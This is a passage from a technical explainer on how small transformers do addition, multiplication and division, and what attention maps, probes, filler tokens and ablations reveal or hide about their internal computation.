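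The same trick explains why division by 256 is so much harder. The remainder can have three digits, so without a written remainder the network would have to use the last three digits of the dividend so far and up to three quotient digits. For the second line of the example, it would compute 677 − 6 × 256 = −859 and add 1000 to get 141. On later lines, it would have to compute products such as 655 × 256 in the middle of a single forward pass.

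Reversed multiplication allows the same kind of recovery, as the example of 57257 × 2 showed. Qiu and colleagues attribute the handling of cascading carries to the head that attends mainly to answer digits already written. A construction for addition shows how a transformer can implement this kind of recovery.

In *Arithmetic Transformers Can Length-Generalize in Both Operand Length and Count* (2024), Cho, Cha and colleagues set the weights of a one-layer, four-head network by hand so that it provably adds long lists of numbers. The network writes a running total after each number, with the digits reversed. For 57 + 48 + 96, the totals 057, 105 and 201 appear as 750, 501 and 102. Suppose the network has just written the 1 of 102 and must now find the tens digit. One head attends to the tens digits of 96 and 105, which are 9 and 0, and adds them to get 9. Another attends to the units digits,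 6 and 5, and adds them to get 11. The MLP must then account for any carry from the units column.

It can find out by subtracting the digit already written. If s is the sum of the two digits in a column and w is the digit written for it, then

$$s - w = 10 \times \text{carry out} - \text{carry in}$$

Subtracting a result digit from the sum of the two operand digits in the same position shows whether there was a carry out. The difference is 0 or −1 without a carry and 10 or 9 with one. For example, if the units digits are 6 and 5, the result digit is 1 and the difference is 6 + 5 − 1 = 10, so there is a carry. If the operands' tens digits add to 9, the tens digit of the answer is then the last digit of 9 + 1, which is 0. *Position Coupling* (Cho, Cha and colleagues, 2024) had already used this rule to construct a one-layer, two-head network that adds two numbers.

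This is the best case for reading such a map as a sign of a real algorithm, because attending to the previous column and the digit written for it is enough to handle carries of any length. As in reversed multiplication, the heads work in parallel on each digit, but the model writes the digits one at a time.

### What written steps do to the map

Cho and colleagues also trained networks in the ordinary way and compared their attention maps with those of the construction. They averaged the maps over 1,000 questions, each with 11 numbers of 11 digits. In a one-layer network that wrote out running totals, most rows of each head's map had at most two bright cells, one in the list of numbers and one in the previous total. In a six-layer network that gave the answer without writing totals, the map had 11 diagonal lines, one for each number in the list. Written steps seem to make attention sparse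 because the network has to add only two numbers at a time.

The comparison is suggestive, but the networks differed in more than the written totals. The one-layer network also had coupled positions, in which digits that belong together share a position label. These labels indicate where to attend, so a tidy map is partly a result of how the input was designed. The maps also leave out weights below 0.01. Each sequence has about 320 tokens, so the omitted weights could together make up much of a row's attention.

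The networks' accuracy on longer questions is better evidence that the written totals matter. Cho and colleagues trained them on at most 10 numbers of at most 10 digits each. With written totals and coupled positions, a two-layer network with two heads per layer solved at least 90 per cent of questions at every size tested, up to 30 numbers of 30 digits each. Without written totals, accuracy fell to almost zero outside the training range, even with coupled positions. These results are consistent with a network that repeats one small step, but they don't establish how it carries out that step.

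### Dependence that leaves no trace on the map

In Cho and colleagues' construction, the head that detects the carry attends to the 6 and the 5 but not to the 1 already written. As in Quirke and Barez's addition network, the latest digit can reach the MLP through the residual stream without appearing in the attention map.

Cabannes, Arnal and colleagues (2024), in *Iteration Head*, found trained networks that work this way. They used tasks in which the network reads a list of inputs and writes a list of states, each of which follows from the previous state and the next input by a fixed rule:

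$$s_t = F(s_{t-1}, x_t)$$

In the parity task, for instance, the state is 1 if the number of 1s so far is odd and 0 if it is even. Long division has the same form, with the remainder as the state and the next digit of the dividend as the input.

The networks had two layers with one head each. In the first layer, every position that outputs a state attends to the marker at the end of the inputs. The network compares the marker's position with the current one to compute how many states it has already written. The head in the second layer uses this number to attend to the next input. The last MLP then combines that input with the previous state, which is the token at the current position. Cabannes and colleagues call this arrangement an iteration head. The first layer's attention map has a bright column at the marker, and the second layer's has a bright diagonal across the inputs. Neither map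 shows attention to the earlier states.

They tested this interpretation by intervening on the attention weights. Accuracy stayed perfect when they removed every link except these two, but fell almost to the level of guessing when they removed either one. A similar test on Qiu and colleagues' division network would block attention to the written remainder and leave the rest of the line above visible.

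Another experiment bears directly on the question of order. Cabannes and colleagues trained a network to copy its inputs, so that each state was simply the next input and no state depended on the one before. They then retrained only the last MLP on parity, where every state depends on the one before. The network reached 100 per cent accuracy in fewer than 20 passes through the training data. Retraining the last MLP can't alter how the heads choose where to attend, because it comes after them, and the maps in these networks hardly vary with the input symbols. So practically the same attention map accompanied a task whose parts are independent and a task that the network solved serially. (In other cases, Cabannes and colleagues found that the update rule was spread over several components, so a change of rule might affect more than the MLP.)

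A model may also recompute each result from the inputs, at least in easy tasks. A one-layer network learned to write correct parity states too, although an iteration head needs two layers. It may have counted the 1s again for every state. Division has no comparably simple way to start again from the operands, which is another reason to think that the one-layer division network uses its written remainders.

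### Evidence for parallel parts

Attention to earlier lines doesn't show whether the heads at one position do separate parts of the work. To test that, a researcher would have to change the output of one head at a time. In one row of Cho and colleagues' example, one head supplies 9 for the current column and another supplies 11 for the column before, so the correct next digit is 0. Replacing the 11 with 1 removes the carry, so the digit should become 9. Replacing the 9 with 4 should make it 5, and making both replacements should make it 4. The hand-built network is bound to behave this way. If a trained network did too, that would be good reason to say that its heads supply the column sum and the carry information separately and that the MLP combines them. For division, Qiu and colleagues rely on attention maps and loss curves, and the head ablations they report come from multiplication.

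In multiplication, unlike division, whole lines can also be parallel in a sense. For 57257 × 51422, Qiu and colleagues' written steps multiply 57257 by 5, 1, 4, 2 and 2 in turn. The network writes these products one after another, but none depends on the others. If a researcher changed the third product from 229028 to 229128, the two products after it should stay the same, and only the final answer should change, from 2944269454 to 2944279454. In the division, changing one remainder should alter every line that follows.

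## Where are intermediate results kept when none are written down?

A network that answers without writing out its steps has to hold any partial products in the residual stream, rather than in text that a researcher can read and change. In *Why Can't Transformers Learn Multiplication?*, Bai, Pres and colleagues (2025) trained a transformer with two layers and four heads to multiply two four-digit numbers. From its attention maps, they concluded that it stores products of digit pairs at earlier positions and collects them when it computes an answer digit that depends on them. The study is still a preprint; its contact author, Andrew Lee, listed no later version in *Publications* in 2026.

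### Training with disappearing steps

At first, the training text contained written steps between each question and its answer. For 8331 × 5015, the steps multiply 8331 by each digit of 5015 in turn, starting with the units, and keep a running sum: 41655 + 83310 (124965), and so on. (The example printed in the paper drops a digit from the first and last products.) After each pass through the 80,800 training examples, Bai and colleagues deleted eight more tokens from the start of the steps, until only the question and answer remained. They call this method implicit chain of thought. After 13 passes, the network answered all 1,000 test questions correctly.

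A network of the same size trained only on questions and answers from the start got about 1 per cent of whole answers and 81 per cent of individual digits right. It did no better after 60 passes, and neither did a network with 12 layers and eight heads.

Both methods used reversed order, so the order of the digits doesn't explain the difference. The 1 per cent result comes from one training set and one procedure, so it doesn't show that transformers can't learn multiplication without written steps. Qiu and colleagues' deeper network got 99.9 per cent of reversed multiplications right with answers only. *On the Mirage of Long-Range Dependency, with an Application to Integer Multiplication* (Wei, 2026) attributes that result to a combination of techniques, such as reversed answers, more layers, practice on short numbers first and a balanced choice of examples.

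### The arithmetic of one digit

Number the digits of each operand from the units up, so that 8331 has a₀ = 1, a₁ = 3, a₂ = 3 and a₃ = 8, and 5015 has b₀ = 5, b₁ = 1, b₂ = 0 and b₃ = 5. Column k of the answer collects every product whose indices add up to k:

$$s_k = \sum_{i+j=k} a_i b_j, \qquad \hat{c}_k = s_k + r_{k-1}, \qquad c_k = \hat{c}_k \bmod 10, \qquad r_k = \left\lfloor \frac{\hat{c}_k}{10} \right\rfloor$$

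Here r is the carry, which is zero going into the units column, and c is the answer digit. The running value ĉ is the column's total including the carry, and it determines both c and the next carry.

| Column k | Products | s | Carry in | ĉ | Digit | Carry out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1×5 | 5 | 0 | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| 1 | 3×5 + 1×1 | 16 | 0 | 16 | 6 | 1 |
| 2 | 3×5 + 3×1 + 1×0 | 18 | 1 | 19 | 9 | 1 |
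| 3 | 8×5 + 3×1 + 3×0 + 1×5 | 48 | 1 | 49 | 9 | 4 |
| 4 | 8×1 + 3×0 + 3×5 | 23 | 4 | 27 | 7 | 2 |
| 5 | 8×0 + 3×5 | 15 | 2 | 17 | 7 | 1 |
| 6 | 8×5 | 40 | 1 | 41 | 1 | 4 |
| 7 | none | 0 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 0 |

The digits form 41779965 when read from the bottom up. A digit in the middle of the answer can depend on every product in its own column and in all the columns below it. Bai and colleagues call this a long-range dependency and say it causes ordinary training to fail. Wei disagrees, arguing that the distance comes from laying the numbers out in a line and processing them in a fixed number of layers. Each step of long multiplication involves only neighbouring cells when the digit products are arranged on a grid.

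### The attention tree

The network receives 1338*5105, followed by some % and # markers, and then writes 56997714. After writing 5 and 6, it predicts the 9, which is c₂, in the row of the 6. In that row, one second-layer head attends to the positions of b₀, b₂ and c₁, and another attends to b₃, a # marker and c₀.

Going by the labels, these heads read 5, 0 and 6, and 5, # and 5. That makes no sense as a calculation of c₂, which needs two 3s from the first operand. The explanation is in the first layer, where heads at the earlier positions have already read pairs of digits:

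| Storage position | Token there | Pairs that first-layer heads read | Products |
|---|---|---|---|
| b₀ | 5 | a₂ and b₀ | 3×5 = 15 |
| b₂ | 0 | a₁ and b₁; a₀ and b₂ | 3×1 = 3; 1×0 = 0 |
| b₃ | 5 | a₀ and b₁ | 1×1 = 1 |
| c₀ | 5 | a₁ and b₀; a₀ and b₁ | 3×5 = 15; 1×1 = 1 |

The positions of b₀ and b₂ cover the three products in column 2, which add up to 18. The position of c₀ covers the two products in column 1, which add up to 16 and produce the carry of 1. Bai and colleagues describe this arrangement as an attention tree, in which the storage positions combine single digits into pairs and the row that predicts the answer digit combines the pairs. They report that the maps allow the same reconstruction for all eight answer digits.

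If this account is right, the column labelled 0 contains what the network needs to compute 3×1, and the column labelled # may also contain information for computing a product. Each label on an attention map names the input token at that position. In the first layer, the vector at that position contains little beyond information about that token. By the second layer, it also contains whatever the first layer added, so the label no longer reliably describes what the vector contains.

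The tree's parts are parallel in a stronger sense than the heads of a one-layer network. The positions of b₀, b₂ and b₃ can collect their pairs at the same time because none depends on another's result, and the second layer then depends on all of them. The network still writes the answer digits one at a time, so the position of c₀, for example, can store something only after the first 5 has been written.

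The tree also differs from the written steps used in training, which multiplied the whole of 8331 by one digit at a time, whereas the tree groups products by column. For the division networks, the researchers had written out the breakdown of the task, but here the training text did not specify the columns. If the network uses this grouping, it must have found it itself.

One branch, the product a₀b₀, is missing from the attention map. Bai and colleagues treat this product as necessary for c₂, because the units column could send a carry into column 1, but they can't say how the network obtains it. They suggest that the network reuses digits fetched at other positions, or that one head attends to a₀ too weakly for the map to show clearly.

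The network may not need the product, because it could recover the carry from the digit already written, as in reversed multiplication by a single digit. The digits of column 1 give 16 and the written digit is 6, so no carry came in. This works for c₂ because the units column can't carry more than 8. In higher columns, carries can exceed 9 (in 9999 × 9999 they reach 35), and then the previous column and its written digit are no longer enough to determine the carry.

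### Why a head that reads two digits has not multiplied them

Take a first-layer head that gives weight α to digit a and the rest of its weight to digit b. Leaving aside information about position, its output is

$$\alpha A + (1-\alpha) B$$

where A and B are the vectors that the head's value-output map produces from the two digits. Whatever the vectors are, this is one term that depends only on a plus one term that depends only on b, and no such sum can equal the product for all digits. If f(a) + g(b) = ab always held, then f(1) + g(1) = 1 and f(0) + g(0) = 0, so these four terms would add up to 1. But f(1) + g(0) = 0 and f(0) + g(1) = 0 as well, so the same four terms would add up to 0.

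The head can keep different pairs of digits distinct. Its outputs for the 100 possible pairs form a Minkowski sum, the set obtained by adding every member of one set to every member of another. When Bai and colleagues plotted the outputs in three dimensions, they found clusters that each corresponded to one value of one digit. Within each cluster, the values of the other digit formed a smaller copy of the overall pattern, because the same value-output map processes both digits. With weights of 0.8 and 0.2, the inner copy would be a quarter of the size of the outer one. With equal weights, 3 and 5 would give the same point as 5 and 3, which is harmless because their product is also the same.

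If the first-layer MLP multiplies the two digits, the storage position contains a partial product. Otherwise it contains only the digits, and the last MLP has to do all the multiplying at the position that predicts the answer digit. Bai and colleagues describe stored products, but the attention maps look the same in both cases.

The probe that Bai and colleagues trained to read the running value can help show where the multiplication happens. It is a linear readout, so it can add but not multiply, and it reads the vector in the answer row after the second layer's heads but before the last MLP. If no products existed at that point and the attention weights did not vary with the digits, the probe could at best add up contributions from single digits. For random digits, this would leave a typical error of about 8 for each product, or about 14 for the three products in column 2. An error well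 below that would mean that the multiplication happens earlier, most likely in the first-layer MLP. Bai and colleagues report that the probe was much more accurate on the network that multiplies correctly than on the one that doesn't, which is consistent with earlier multiplication. The second layer's heads would then only have to add products, which heads can do.

The successful network also arranges the ten digits as a pentagonal prism just before it produces its output. The even digits form one pentagon and the odd digits form the other. A digit's parity and its remainder after division by 5 determine the digit, so this is a sensible way to represent the last digit of a running value. Six periodic functions reproduce the pattern with a median R² of 0.99 (1 would be a perfect fit). Six functions would reach only about 0.56 on ten random numbers, so flexibility alone doesn't explain the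 fit. The pattern shows how the network represents the answer but doesn't show where the products came from.

### Which evidence bears on the tree

The evidence for the tree itself is the attention maps, which Bai and colleagues averaged over 1,000 questions from outside the training data. Mean weights of 0.5 on both b₀ and b₂ could come from a head that attends to both positions in every question, or from one that attends to one position in half the questions and the other in the rest. Only the first pattern would be a tree that collects all the products of a column.

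Bai and colleagues replaced one operand digit at random and measured how much the score of each answer digit changed, using 1,000 samples for each combination. The successful network responded to the digits that the arithmetic requires. In the network with ordinary training, which fails, the middle answer digits lacked some of these links to the lower operand digits. The test is useful evidence about the failing network but adds little about the successful one, because any network that gets every test question right has to respond to the digits that determine the answers, whatever route the information takes.

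The probe result is stronger evidence than correct digits alone, since a network could produce those without forming the running value in a readable way. But the probe was only used to detect ĉ in the answer rows. Probing for 3×1 at the position of b₂ would have tested the storage claim more directly.

Bai and colleagues also used the running value to repair ordinary training. They attached a linear readout to each of two second-layer heads and penalised the network when the readouts missed the running value:

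$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{text}} + \lambda \cdot \frac{1}{2}\sum_{h}\frac{1}{8}\sum_{k=0}^{7}\left(z_k^{h} - \hat{c}_k\right)^2$$

The first term is the usual next-token prediction loss, λ sets the strength of the penalty, and z is head h's estimate for column k. In the example, the targets are 5, 16, 19, 49, 27, 17, 41 and 4. A two-layer network trained with this auxiliary loss, and without written steps, reached 99 per cent accuracy.

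That is good evidence that ordinary training fails because the network doesn't find the running value. It doesn't test the tree, because the penalty pushes the network toward the right total without specifying where to keep the products. The new network's attention map was only partly the same. Its first layer also attended to pairs of digits, but one head in its second layer attended to all the digits needed for a column at once. Bai and colleagues call the mechanism similar, "but not necessarily exact".

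They describe their work as a partial reverse-engineering, and they report no experiment that disables or replaces the contents of a storage position. Such an experiment would be simple to set up. A researcher could take the vector at b₂ after the first layer from a run on 8371 × 5015 = 41980565 and insert it into the run on 8331 × 5015, changing nothing else. Both products end in 65 and both questions have 0 at b₂, but a₁ is 7 in the first question and 3 in the second. If the network takes a₁b₁ from that position, it will compute 15 + 7 + 0 plus the original carry of 1, which is 23, and write 3; if it doesn't use the position, it will still write 9. A 3 couldn't come from the network switching to the other question's answer, because the third digit from the right in 41980565 is 5.

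### Storage at filler tokens

Researchers have run interventions of this kind in other models by placing filler tokens, such as a row of dots, between the question and the answer. The dots contain no information about the question, so if they improve accuracy, the likely reason is the computation at their positions.

In *Let's Think Dot by Dot*, Pfau, Merrill and Bowman (2024) trained a four-layer transformer to decide whether a list contains three numbers that add up to zero in every digit, ignoring carries. The list 01, 10, 73, 27 contains such a triple, because the tens digits of the last three numbers add up to 10 and so do the units digits. The network reached 100 per cent accuracy with dots before the answer but failed without them, even with five times as many training steps.

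Pfau and colleagues describe how dots could store intermediate results. Each dot attends to two of the numbers and forms their sum, the next layer checks for a third number that matches, and the answer row then attends to the dots. This procedure has the same structure as the attention tree, though they present it as something the network could carry out, not as a circuit they found in it. Extra dots make room for many independent parts, such as pair sums or digit products, but not for a longer chain of dependent steps, because they don't add layers.

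The network also had to learn to use the dots from worked examples with independent steps, because examples in which later steps depended on earlier ones were not enough. This may be relevant to Bai and colleagues' network, which could also multiply only after training either on steps that were later removed or with the running values as an extra target.

Some large language models now benefit from filler tokens without special training. *Reading Between the Dots* (Brauer, Verdun and Marks, 2026) studied two of them, DeepSeek V3 and Kimi K2. On small systems of equations, filler raised DeepSeek V3's accuracy from 31 to 61 per cent. Without filler, the answer position gave up to 15.8 per cent of its attention to the question. With 100 dots as filler, the question received only 3 to 4 per cent in the same layer, and the dots received 18 per cent. Someone who went only by the token labels on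 the attention map would think that the model had largely stopped using the question.

Brauer and colleagues examined the dots by applying the model's final output matrix to vectors from earlier layers, which shows the token the model would predict if each vector came from the last layer. In questions such as "What is the atomic number of tungsten plus the atomic number of carbon?", the first atomic number tended to appear at early dots and the second at later ones. The sum appeared in late layers just before the answer.

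They then moved the contents. As a transformer generates text, each head keeps the key of every earlier position and also its value, the vector that later rows copy from it. Brauer and colleagues took the keys and values at the dots from one question and inserted them into another that differed only in the first number to be recalled. They measured how far this moved the first question's answer up the model's ranking of possible tokens:

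| Positions replaced | Rise in rank |
|---|---|
| All the filler positions | 70 places (from 88 to 18) |
| The 12 where the first number was readable | 65 places |
| The 41 others | 12 places |

This is direct evidence that the model keeps a particular number at particular positions and uses it. The result also holds for numbers the model has to calculate. In the systems of equations, replacing the contents of 100 dots moved the other question's answer from rank 236 to rank 15.

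The effect on the final output was smaller. The model switched completely to the other question's answer in 6.4 per cent of the systems of equations and in 13 per cent of additions with one recalled number. The original question remains available to the model during these tests, so the model can probably still get some of the information it needs from it.

A model may also leave a stored result unused. In *Chain-of-Thought Tokens are Computer Program Variables*, Zhu, Wang and Sui (2025) trained a 1.5-billion-parameter language model to write out the steps of multiplication, then changed single values in those steps. The later steps often changed accordingly. But when they changed a carry from 0 to 9 in the multiplication of 7967 by 1, the model altered the next digit and still gave 7967 as the product, apparently because it had learned to copy a number multiplied by 1. They also found that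 the model multiplied about as well when a single vector replaced the written result of each digit multiplication. However, they had specified what each vector should contain, so this shows that a model can use such storage, but not that it would develop it unaided.

Models can also differ in where they keep their results. In *SCIT*, Ding, Huang and Yang (2026) studied models that reason by feeding their own vectors back in as inputs instead of writing text. In one of their questions, Alice has 7 red and 8 blue balls and gives away 2 red ones, which leaves 13. They replaced stored contents with those from a question in which 11 red balls remain, so a model that used them should answer 19. The contents that mattered were at the positions of the extra reasoning steps in small models based on GPT-2, but at the positions of the question itself in several models with 8 billion parameters.

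Ding and colleagues also replaced keys and values separately. In the GPT-2 models, replacing only the values at the reasoning steps produced the predicted answer in more than 99 per cent of cases, while replacing only the keys had much less effect. When they inserted values from an unrelated question into one of these models, it kept its original answer in only 21 per cent of cases. Replacing only the values left the model's own keys in place, so it could attend to the same positions but retrieved different contents from them.

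## What does an attention weight leave out?

An attention weight is a multiplier. An attention map shows the weights but not the vectors they multiply or what the network does with the result, so a reader of the map has to supply both.

### The length of the vector

Suppose a head gives weight 0.9 to one position and 0.1 to another, and the value-output map produces a vector of length 0.5 from the first and a vector of length 10 from the second. The head then adds a vector of length 0.45 from the first position and a vector of length 1 from the second, so the first position contributes less than half as much even though its cell in the attention map is nine times brighter.

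Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020), in *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, proposed measuring the length of what a head actually adds. In the notation used for the attention formula, and leaving out constant terms, their measure is

$$\lVert A_{tj}\, W_O W_V\, x_j \rVert = A_{tj}\,\lVert W_O W_V\, x_j \rVert$$

In BERT, a language model with 12 layers of 12 heads each and no causal mask, the vectors that attention weights multiply vary in length. Across 992 passages from Wikipedia, the standard deviation of these lengths was 22 per cent of their mean in an average head. In the most variable head, the shortest vector had length 0.96 and the longest 12.66, so a weight of 0.1 on the longest would add more (1.27) than a weight of 0.9 on the shortest (0.86).

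The errors were largest for tokens with little content. Earlier work had found that BERT's heads put very large weights on the separator tokens that mark the end of a paragraph. Kobayashi and colleagues found that the more weight the separators received, the shorter their vectors tended to be (a rank correlation of −0.69), so their contributions were small. For ordinary words, weight and length were almost unrelated (−0.06).

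The norm-based measure can also mislead when the question is about digits. Suppose the value-output map turns a 3 into the vector (10, 0.3) and a 4 into (10, 0.4). Both vectors have a length of about 10, so the measured contribution is large, but only the small second number depends on the digit. If the map instead writes each digit's value along one direction, a 0 gives a vector of length zero. The measured contribution is then zero, although the MLP can still distinguish the 0 from a 7. For arithmetic, it is more useful to measure how much the head's output changes when the digit changes.

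### Why a head attends and what it copies

Elhage and colleagues show that, ignoring position, each head in a one-layer network without an MLP reduces to two tables with a row and a column for every token in the vocabulary. The query-key table determines how strongly each token attends to each other token. The value-output table determines how attending to a token changes the score of every possible next token. A vocabulary of ten digits, "+" and "=" gives two tables of 144 entries each. The attention map depends only on the query-key table, so it can't show whether attending to a digit makes that digit more or less likely as the next token.

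The reason a head attends to a token can be quite different from what it copies from that token. In *HeadVis*, Luger, Kamath and colleagues (2026) examined a head in Claude Haiku 3.5, an Anthropic language model, as the model processed a poem. From the word "gleam", the head attends to the line break after "dream". It attends there because the two lines rhyme, but it copies the line break, which makes the model more likely to end the line. Someone with only the attention map would see a bright cell connecting two rhyming lines and might well conclude that the head copies the rhyme.

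### Weights that have to go somewhere

The weights in a row add up to 1 even when no position holds useful information for the head. With ten positions and equal scores, each position gets a weight of 0.1. A head that should add nothing therefore needs to put its weight on a position that has little effect on its output, usually the first token. Researchers call such a position an attention sink.

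*Why do LLMs attend to the first token?* (Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues, 2025) reports that about 80 per cent of the heads in Meta's Llama 3.1 405B form strong sinks at the first token. It also describes one head in Google's Gemma 7B that attends sharply to the previous token if that token is an apostrophe and otherwise attends to the start marker. Of the value vectors plotted for this head, the start marker's was the shortest and the apostrophe's the longest. The head therefore changes the residual stream a lot when the previous token is an apostrophe and very little otherwise.

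Barbero and colleagues argue that sinks are useful because they limit how much the positions mix. Without the start marker, Gemma's attention maps became much smoother, and a one-word change, such as "greatest" to "best", disturbed the vectors at other positions more.

Ran-Milo (2026) proves in *Attention Sinks Are Provably Necessary in Softmax Transformers* that one kind of task requires an attention sink. The head must output the average of the preceding tokens' vectors when it reaches a trigger token and output zero everywhere else. Take the digits 4 and 6 after a start marker that contributes nothing. At the trigger, weights of 0.5 on each digit give 5. In other rows, a weight of 0.98 on the marker and 0.01 on each digit gives 0.1, close to zero. The head can't instead keep larger weights on the digits and use the value-output map to erase their vectors, because it would then have nothing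 to average at the trigger.

In a one-layer network, Ran-Milo shows, the weight on the start marker must approach 1 in every row without a trigger as the error approaches 0. In deeper networks, the proof guarantees a sink only in at least one layer and one such row. The cause is the softmax. A version of attention without the requirement that weights add up to 1 can do the same task with no weight on the marker at all. (Ran-Milo's result covers this kind of task, so it doesn't prove that every sink in a trained model is unavoidable.)

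The causal mask makes the first token a natural place for an attention sink. *Understanding the Failure Modes of Transformers* (2025) explains that every later position can attend to the first token, which receives nothing from them.

A small arithmetic model's text may have no start marker to receive an idle head's spare attention weight. In 57+68=, the first token is a digit of the question. If an idle head put its spare weight there, the map would have a bright column at the 5, exactly as it would if the head used the highest digit of the first operand. The spare weight could also go to the "+" and "=" signs, or to filler symbols like the # marker in Bai and colleagues' attention tree. The bright cell at # in that tree may therefore indicate either stored digits or unused weight. Replacing what the head copies from # would help show which it is.

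Some attention sinks may carry information. In discussing models that process both images and text, *BOS Summary* (2026) cites recent work arguing that sinks hold global information that influences the output. In a causal model, the first token can't contain information about later tokens, but the weight it receives can depend on them. For example, if the sink contributes a fixed vector of length 2, a head that gives it a weight of 0.9 on one question and 0.4 on another adds a vector of length 1.8 or 0.8, and the MLP could use the difference.

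### Content that arrives through another position

In one layer, a position with zero weight contributes nothing to the row. With two layers, its content can still reach the row through another position, as in Bai and colleagues' attention tree. For example, suppose the tokens are 5, 6 and "=". In the first layer, the row of the 6 puts all its weight on the 5, and the "=" row puts all its weight on itself. In the second layer, the "=" row puts all its weight on the 6. The "=" row never attends to the 5, but it may receive the 5's content from the position of the 6.

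Abnar and Zuidema (2020), in *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers*, introduced two methods for tracing such detours. Both start by averaging the heads of each layer and mixing the result in equal parts with the identity matrix I, which represents the residual stream carrying each position's own vector forward. Attention rollout then multiplies the matrices of all layers:

$$\hat{A}_\ell = \tfrac{1}{2}\left(A_\ell + I\right), \qquad R = \hat{A}_L \cdots \hat{A}_2 \hat{A}_1$$

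This treats each weight as the proportion of information that passes along a connection. The share that travels along a path is the product of its weights, and rollout adds up the shares of all paths between two positions. Attention flow instead treats each weight as the capacity of a pipe and calculates the most that could flow from an input token to a given row. A single path can then carry as much as its narrowest connection allows. In the example, the two methods give the "=" row these values:

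| Input token | Second-layer weight | Rollout | Flow |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| 6 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| = | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The flow values add up to more than 1 because the method calculates the maximum for each token separately.

Abnar and Zuidema tested rollout and flow on a six-layer network that predicts whether a verb should be singular or plural. They blanked out one word at a time, ranked the words by how much the prediction changed, and compared this ranking with the ranking by attention. For the last layer, the average correlation was 0.29 for raw weights, 0.71 for rollout and 0.70 for flow, so tracing the paths helped on this task. On a sentiment classifier, where they used a different measure of word importance, all three correlations were below 0.15.

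Both methods still use only the attention weights. If the first layer's value-output map erased the 5 in the example, no information about it could reach the "=" row by this route, but rollout would still give the 5 a score of 0.25. Rollout would also give the same values whether the MLP at the position of the 6 turned the two digits into "11" or into a carry. *Interior interpretability with attention rollout* (Biccari, Huang and Zuazua, 2026) therefore uses rollout only to describe how attention connects positions, and warns against treating its scores as causal effects.

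Rollout also treats the residual stream crudely. It gives the connections that carry each vector forward a fixed share of one half. If the existing vector has length 10 and the heads add one of length 1, a share of about ten elevenths would be more realistic. *In Transformer We Trust?* (Mondal and Jagtap, 2026) states that rollout ignores these connections, but the rollout formula includes them.

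Rollout has another drawback for anyone studying staircases. Abnar and Zuidema developed it for networks without a causal mask, and they warn that it favours early tokens in networks that have one. Suppose a masked network has two layers and three tokens, and each token attends equally to itself and every earlier token. The last token attends equally to the first two in each layer, but rollout gives them 0.32 and 0.24 because it also counts the first token's contribution through the second.

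Rollout's other drawback is that its rows can become more alike as it multiplies more layers together. Biccari and colleagues measure this with the Dobrushin coefficient, which is half the largest total difference between any two rows, so it is 0 when all rows are equal. In networks they trained to predict a person's age from metabolic measurements, the rows became more alike with depth. A staircase consists of differences between rows, so rollout may blur it even when each layer's map is sharp. Averaging the heads also hides any division of labour between them, although Abnar and Zuidema note that a researcher can trace heads separately.

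### A small weight that depends on the digit

A position's content may be the reason its weight is low. Luger and colleagues found a head in Claude Haiku 3.5 that tends to attend to the item that doesn't belong. They wrote 185 sentences that each listed five cities as belonging to one country, though one was foreign. In 98 per cent of the sentences, the head attended more strongly from the country's name to the foreign city than to any of the other four. A city with little weight still matters to this head, because its nationality keeps the weight low.

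A head that handled cascading carries could work in a similar way. To find out whether 445 + 555 has a thousands digit, one can go from left to right, skip every column that adds up to 9, and check whether the first remaining column produces a carry. Imagine a second-layer head that does the skipping, using column sums from the first layer. It gives a score of 0 to any column that adds up to 9. Otherwise the hundreds score 15, the tens 10 and the units 5, so that the leftmost remaining column wins. After the softmax, the weights are:

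| Question | Hundreds | Tens | Units | Thousands digit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 445 + 555 | 0.007 | 0.007 | 0.987 | 1 |
| 435 + 555 | less than 0.001 | 0.993 | 0.007 | 0 |

In the first question, the tens column has almost no weight. Yet changing the 4 in that column to a 3 moves nearly all the weight there and changes the answer from 1000 to 990.

The softmax normalizes each score against all the others in its row, so, as Elhage and colleagues note, a weight strictly speaking depends on every position the row can attend to. Mathematical bounds based on attention weights can miss this dependence. Barbero and colleagues, for instance, multiply weights along paths through the layers to bound how much a small change to one token can affect another position, but they deliberately leave out how the change alters the weights themselves.

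With ordinary finite scores, the softmax gives an exact zero only to masked positions, and any other zero on a map is a rounded small number. What it justifies depends on how much the researcher has checked:

| Finding | What follows |
|---|---|
| One head gives a position almost no weight on one question. | On that question, the head copies almost nothing from there into the row, unless the vector is very long. |
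| All heads of a one-layer network do so on one question. | The row receives almost nothing from that position on that question, but another digit there could attract weight and change the prediction. |
| All heads of a one-layer network do so on every question, whichever digit is there. | The row's prediction practically doesn't depend on that digit, except through answer digits already written. |
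| All heads in one layer of a deeper network do so. | The digit may still matter, because its content can reach the row through another position. |

Attention maps averaged over questions need extra care because they hide differences between those questions. Long carry cascades are rare in random additions, so the columns that decide them could look empty on an average map.

### Arithmetic after the reading

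In two studies, researchers traced the calculation itself to the last MLP, which has no attention map. Kruthoff trained six transformers from different random starting points, each with two layers and two heads per layer, on three-digit additions with sums below 1,000. These networks have no causal mask. Three "=" signs follow each question, and the network produces one answer digit at each sign in the same forward pass, so no digit can depend on one already written. All six networks reached perfect accuracy.

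The first layer's maps contain staircases between matching digits of the two operands. If one digit's row attends to the matching digit, the head copies the matching digit, and the residual stream supplies the row's own digit. When Kruthoff removed the residual stream's contribution, average accuracy fell to 13 per cent.

In the second layer, one head always mattered more than the other, and Kruthoff calls it the decision head. He replaced its output with zero, and in a separate test did the same to the final MLP. The figures are the share of correct digits, averaged over the six networks:

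| Questions | Digit | Without the decision head | Without the final MLP |
|---|---|---|---|
| No carry | hundreds | 52% | 90% |
| No carry | tens | 31% | 95% |
| Carry into the hundreds only | hundreds | 100% | 14% |
| Carry into the tens only | tens | 100% | 10% |
| Carry from the units through a 9 in the tens | hundreds | 100% | 12% |
| Carry from the units through a 9 in the tens | tens | 100% | 0% |

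Without the MLP, the networks still got most digits right when no carry was due. When one was due, they almost always wrote a digit that was 1 too low. Without the decision head, they added every carry that was due, but often added 1 where no carry was due. The error rates varied widely between the six networks, so the averages of 52 and 31 per cent don't describe a typical one. The overall pattern is still that the head supplies information about where a carry belongs, and the MLP adds the carry.

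In one of these networks, Kruthoff also disabled about 86 of the MLP's neurons, chosen because they were more active on questions with carries. The network then failed on every carry but still solved the questions without one. So a particular group of neurons within the MLP is necessary for carrying.

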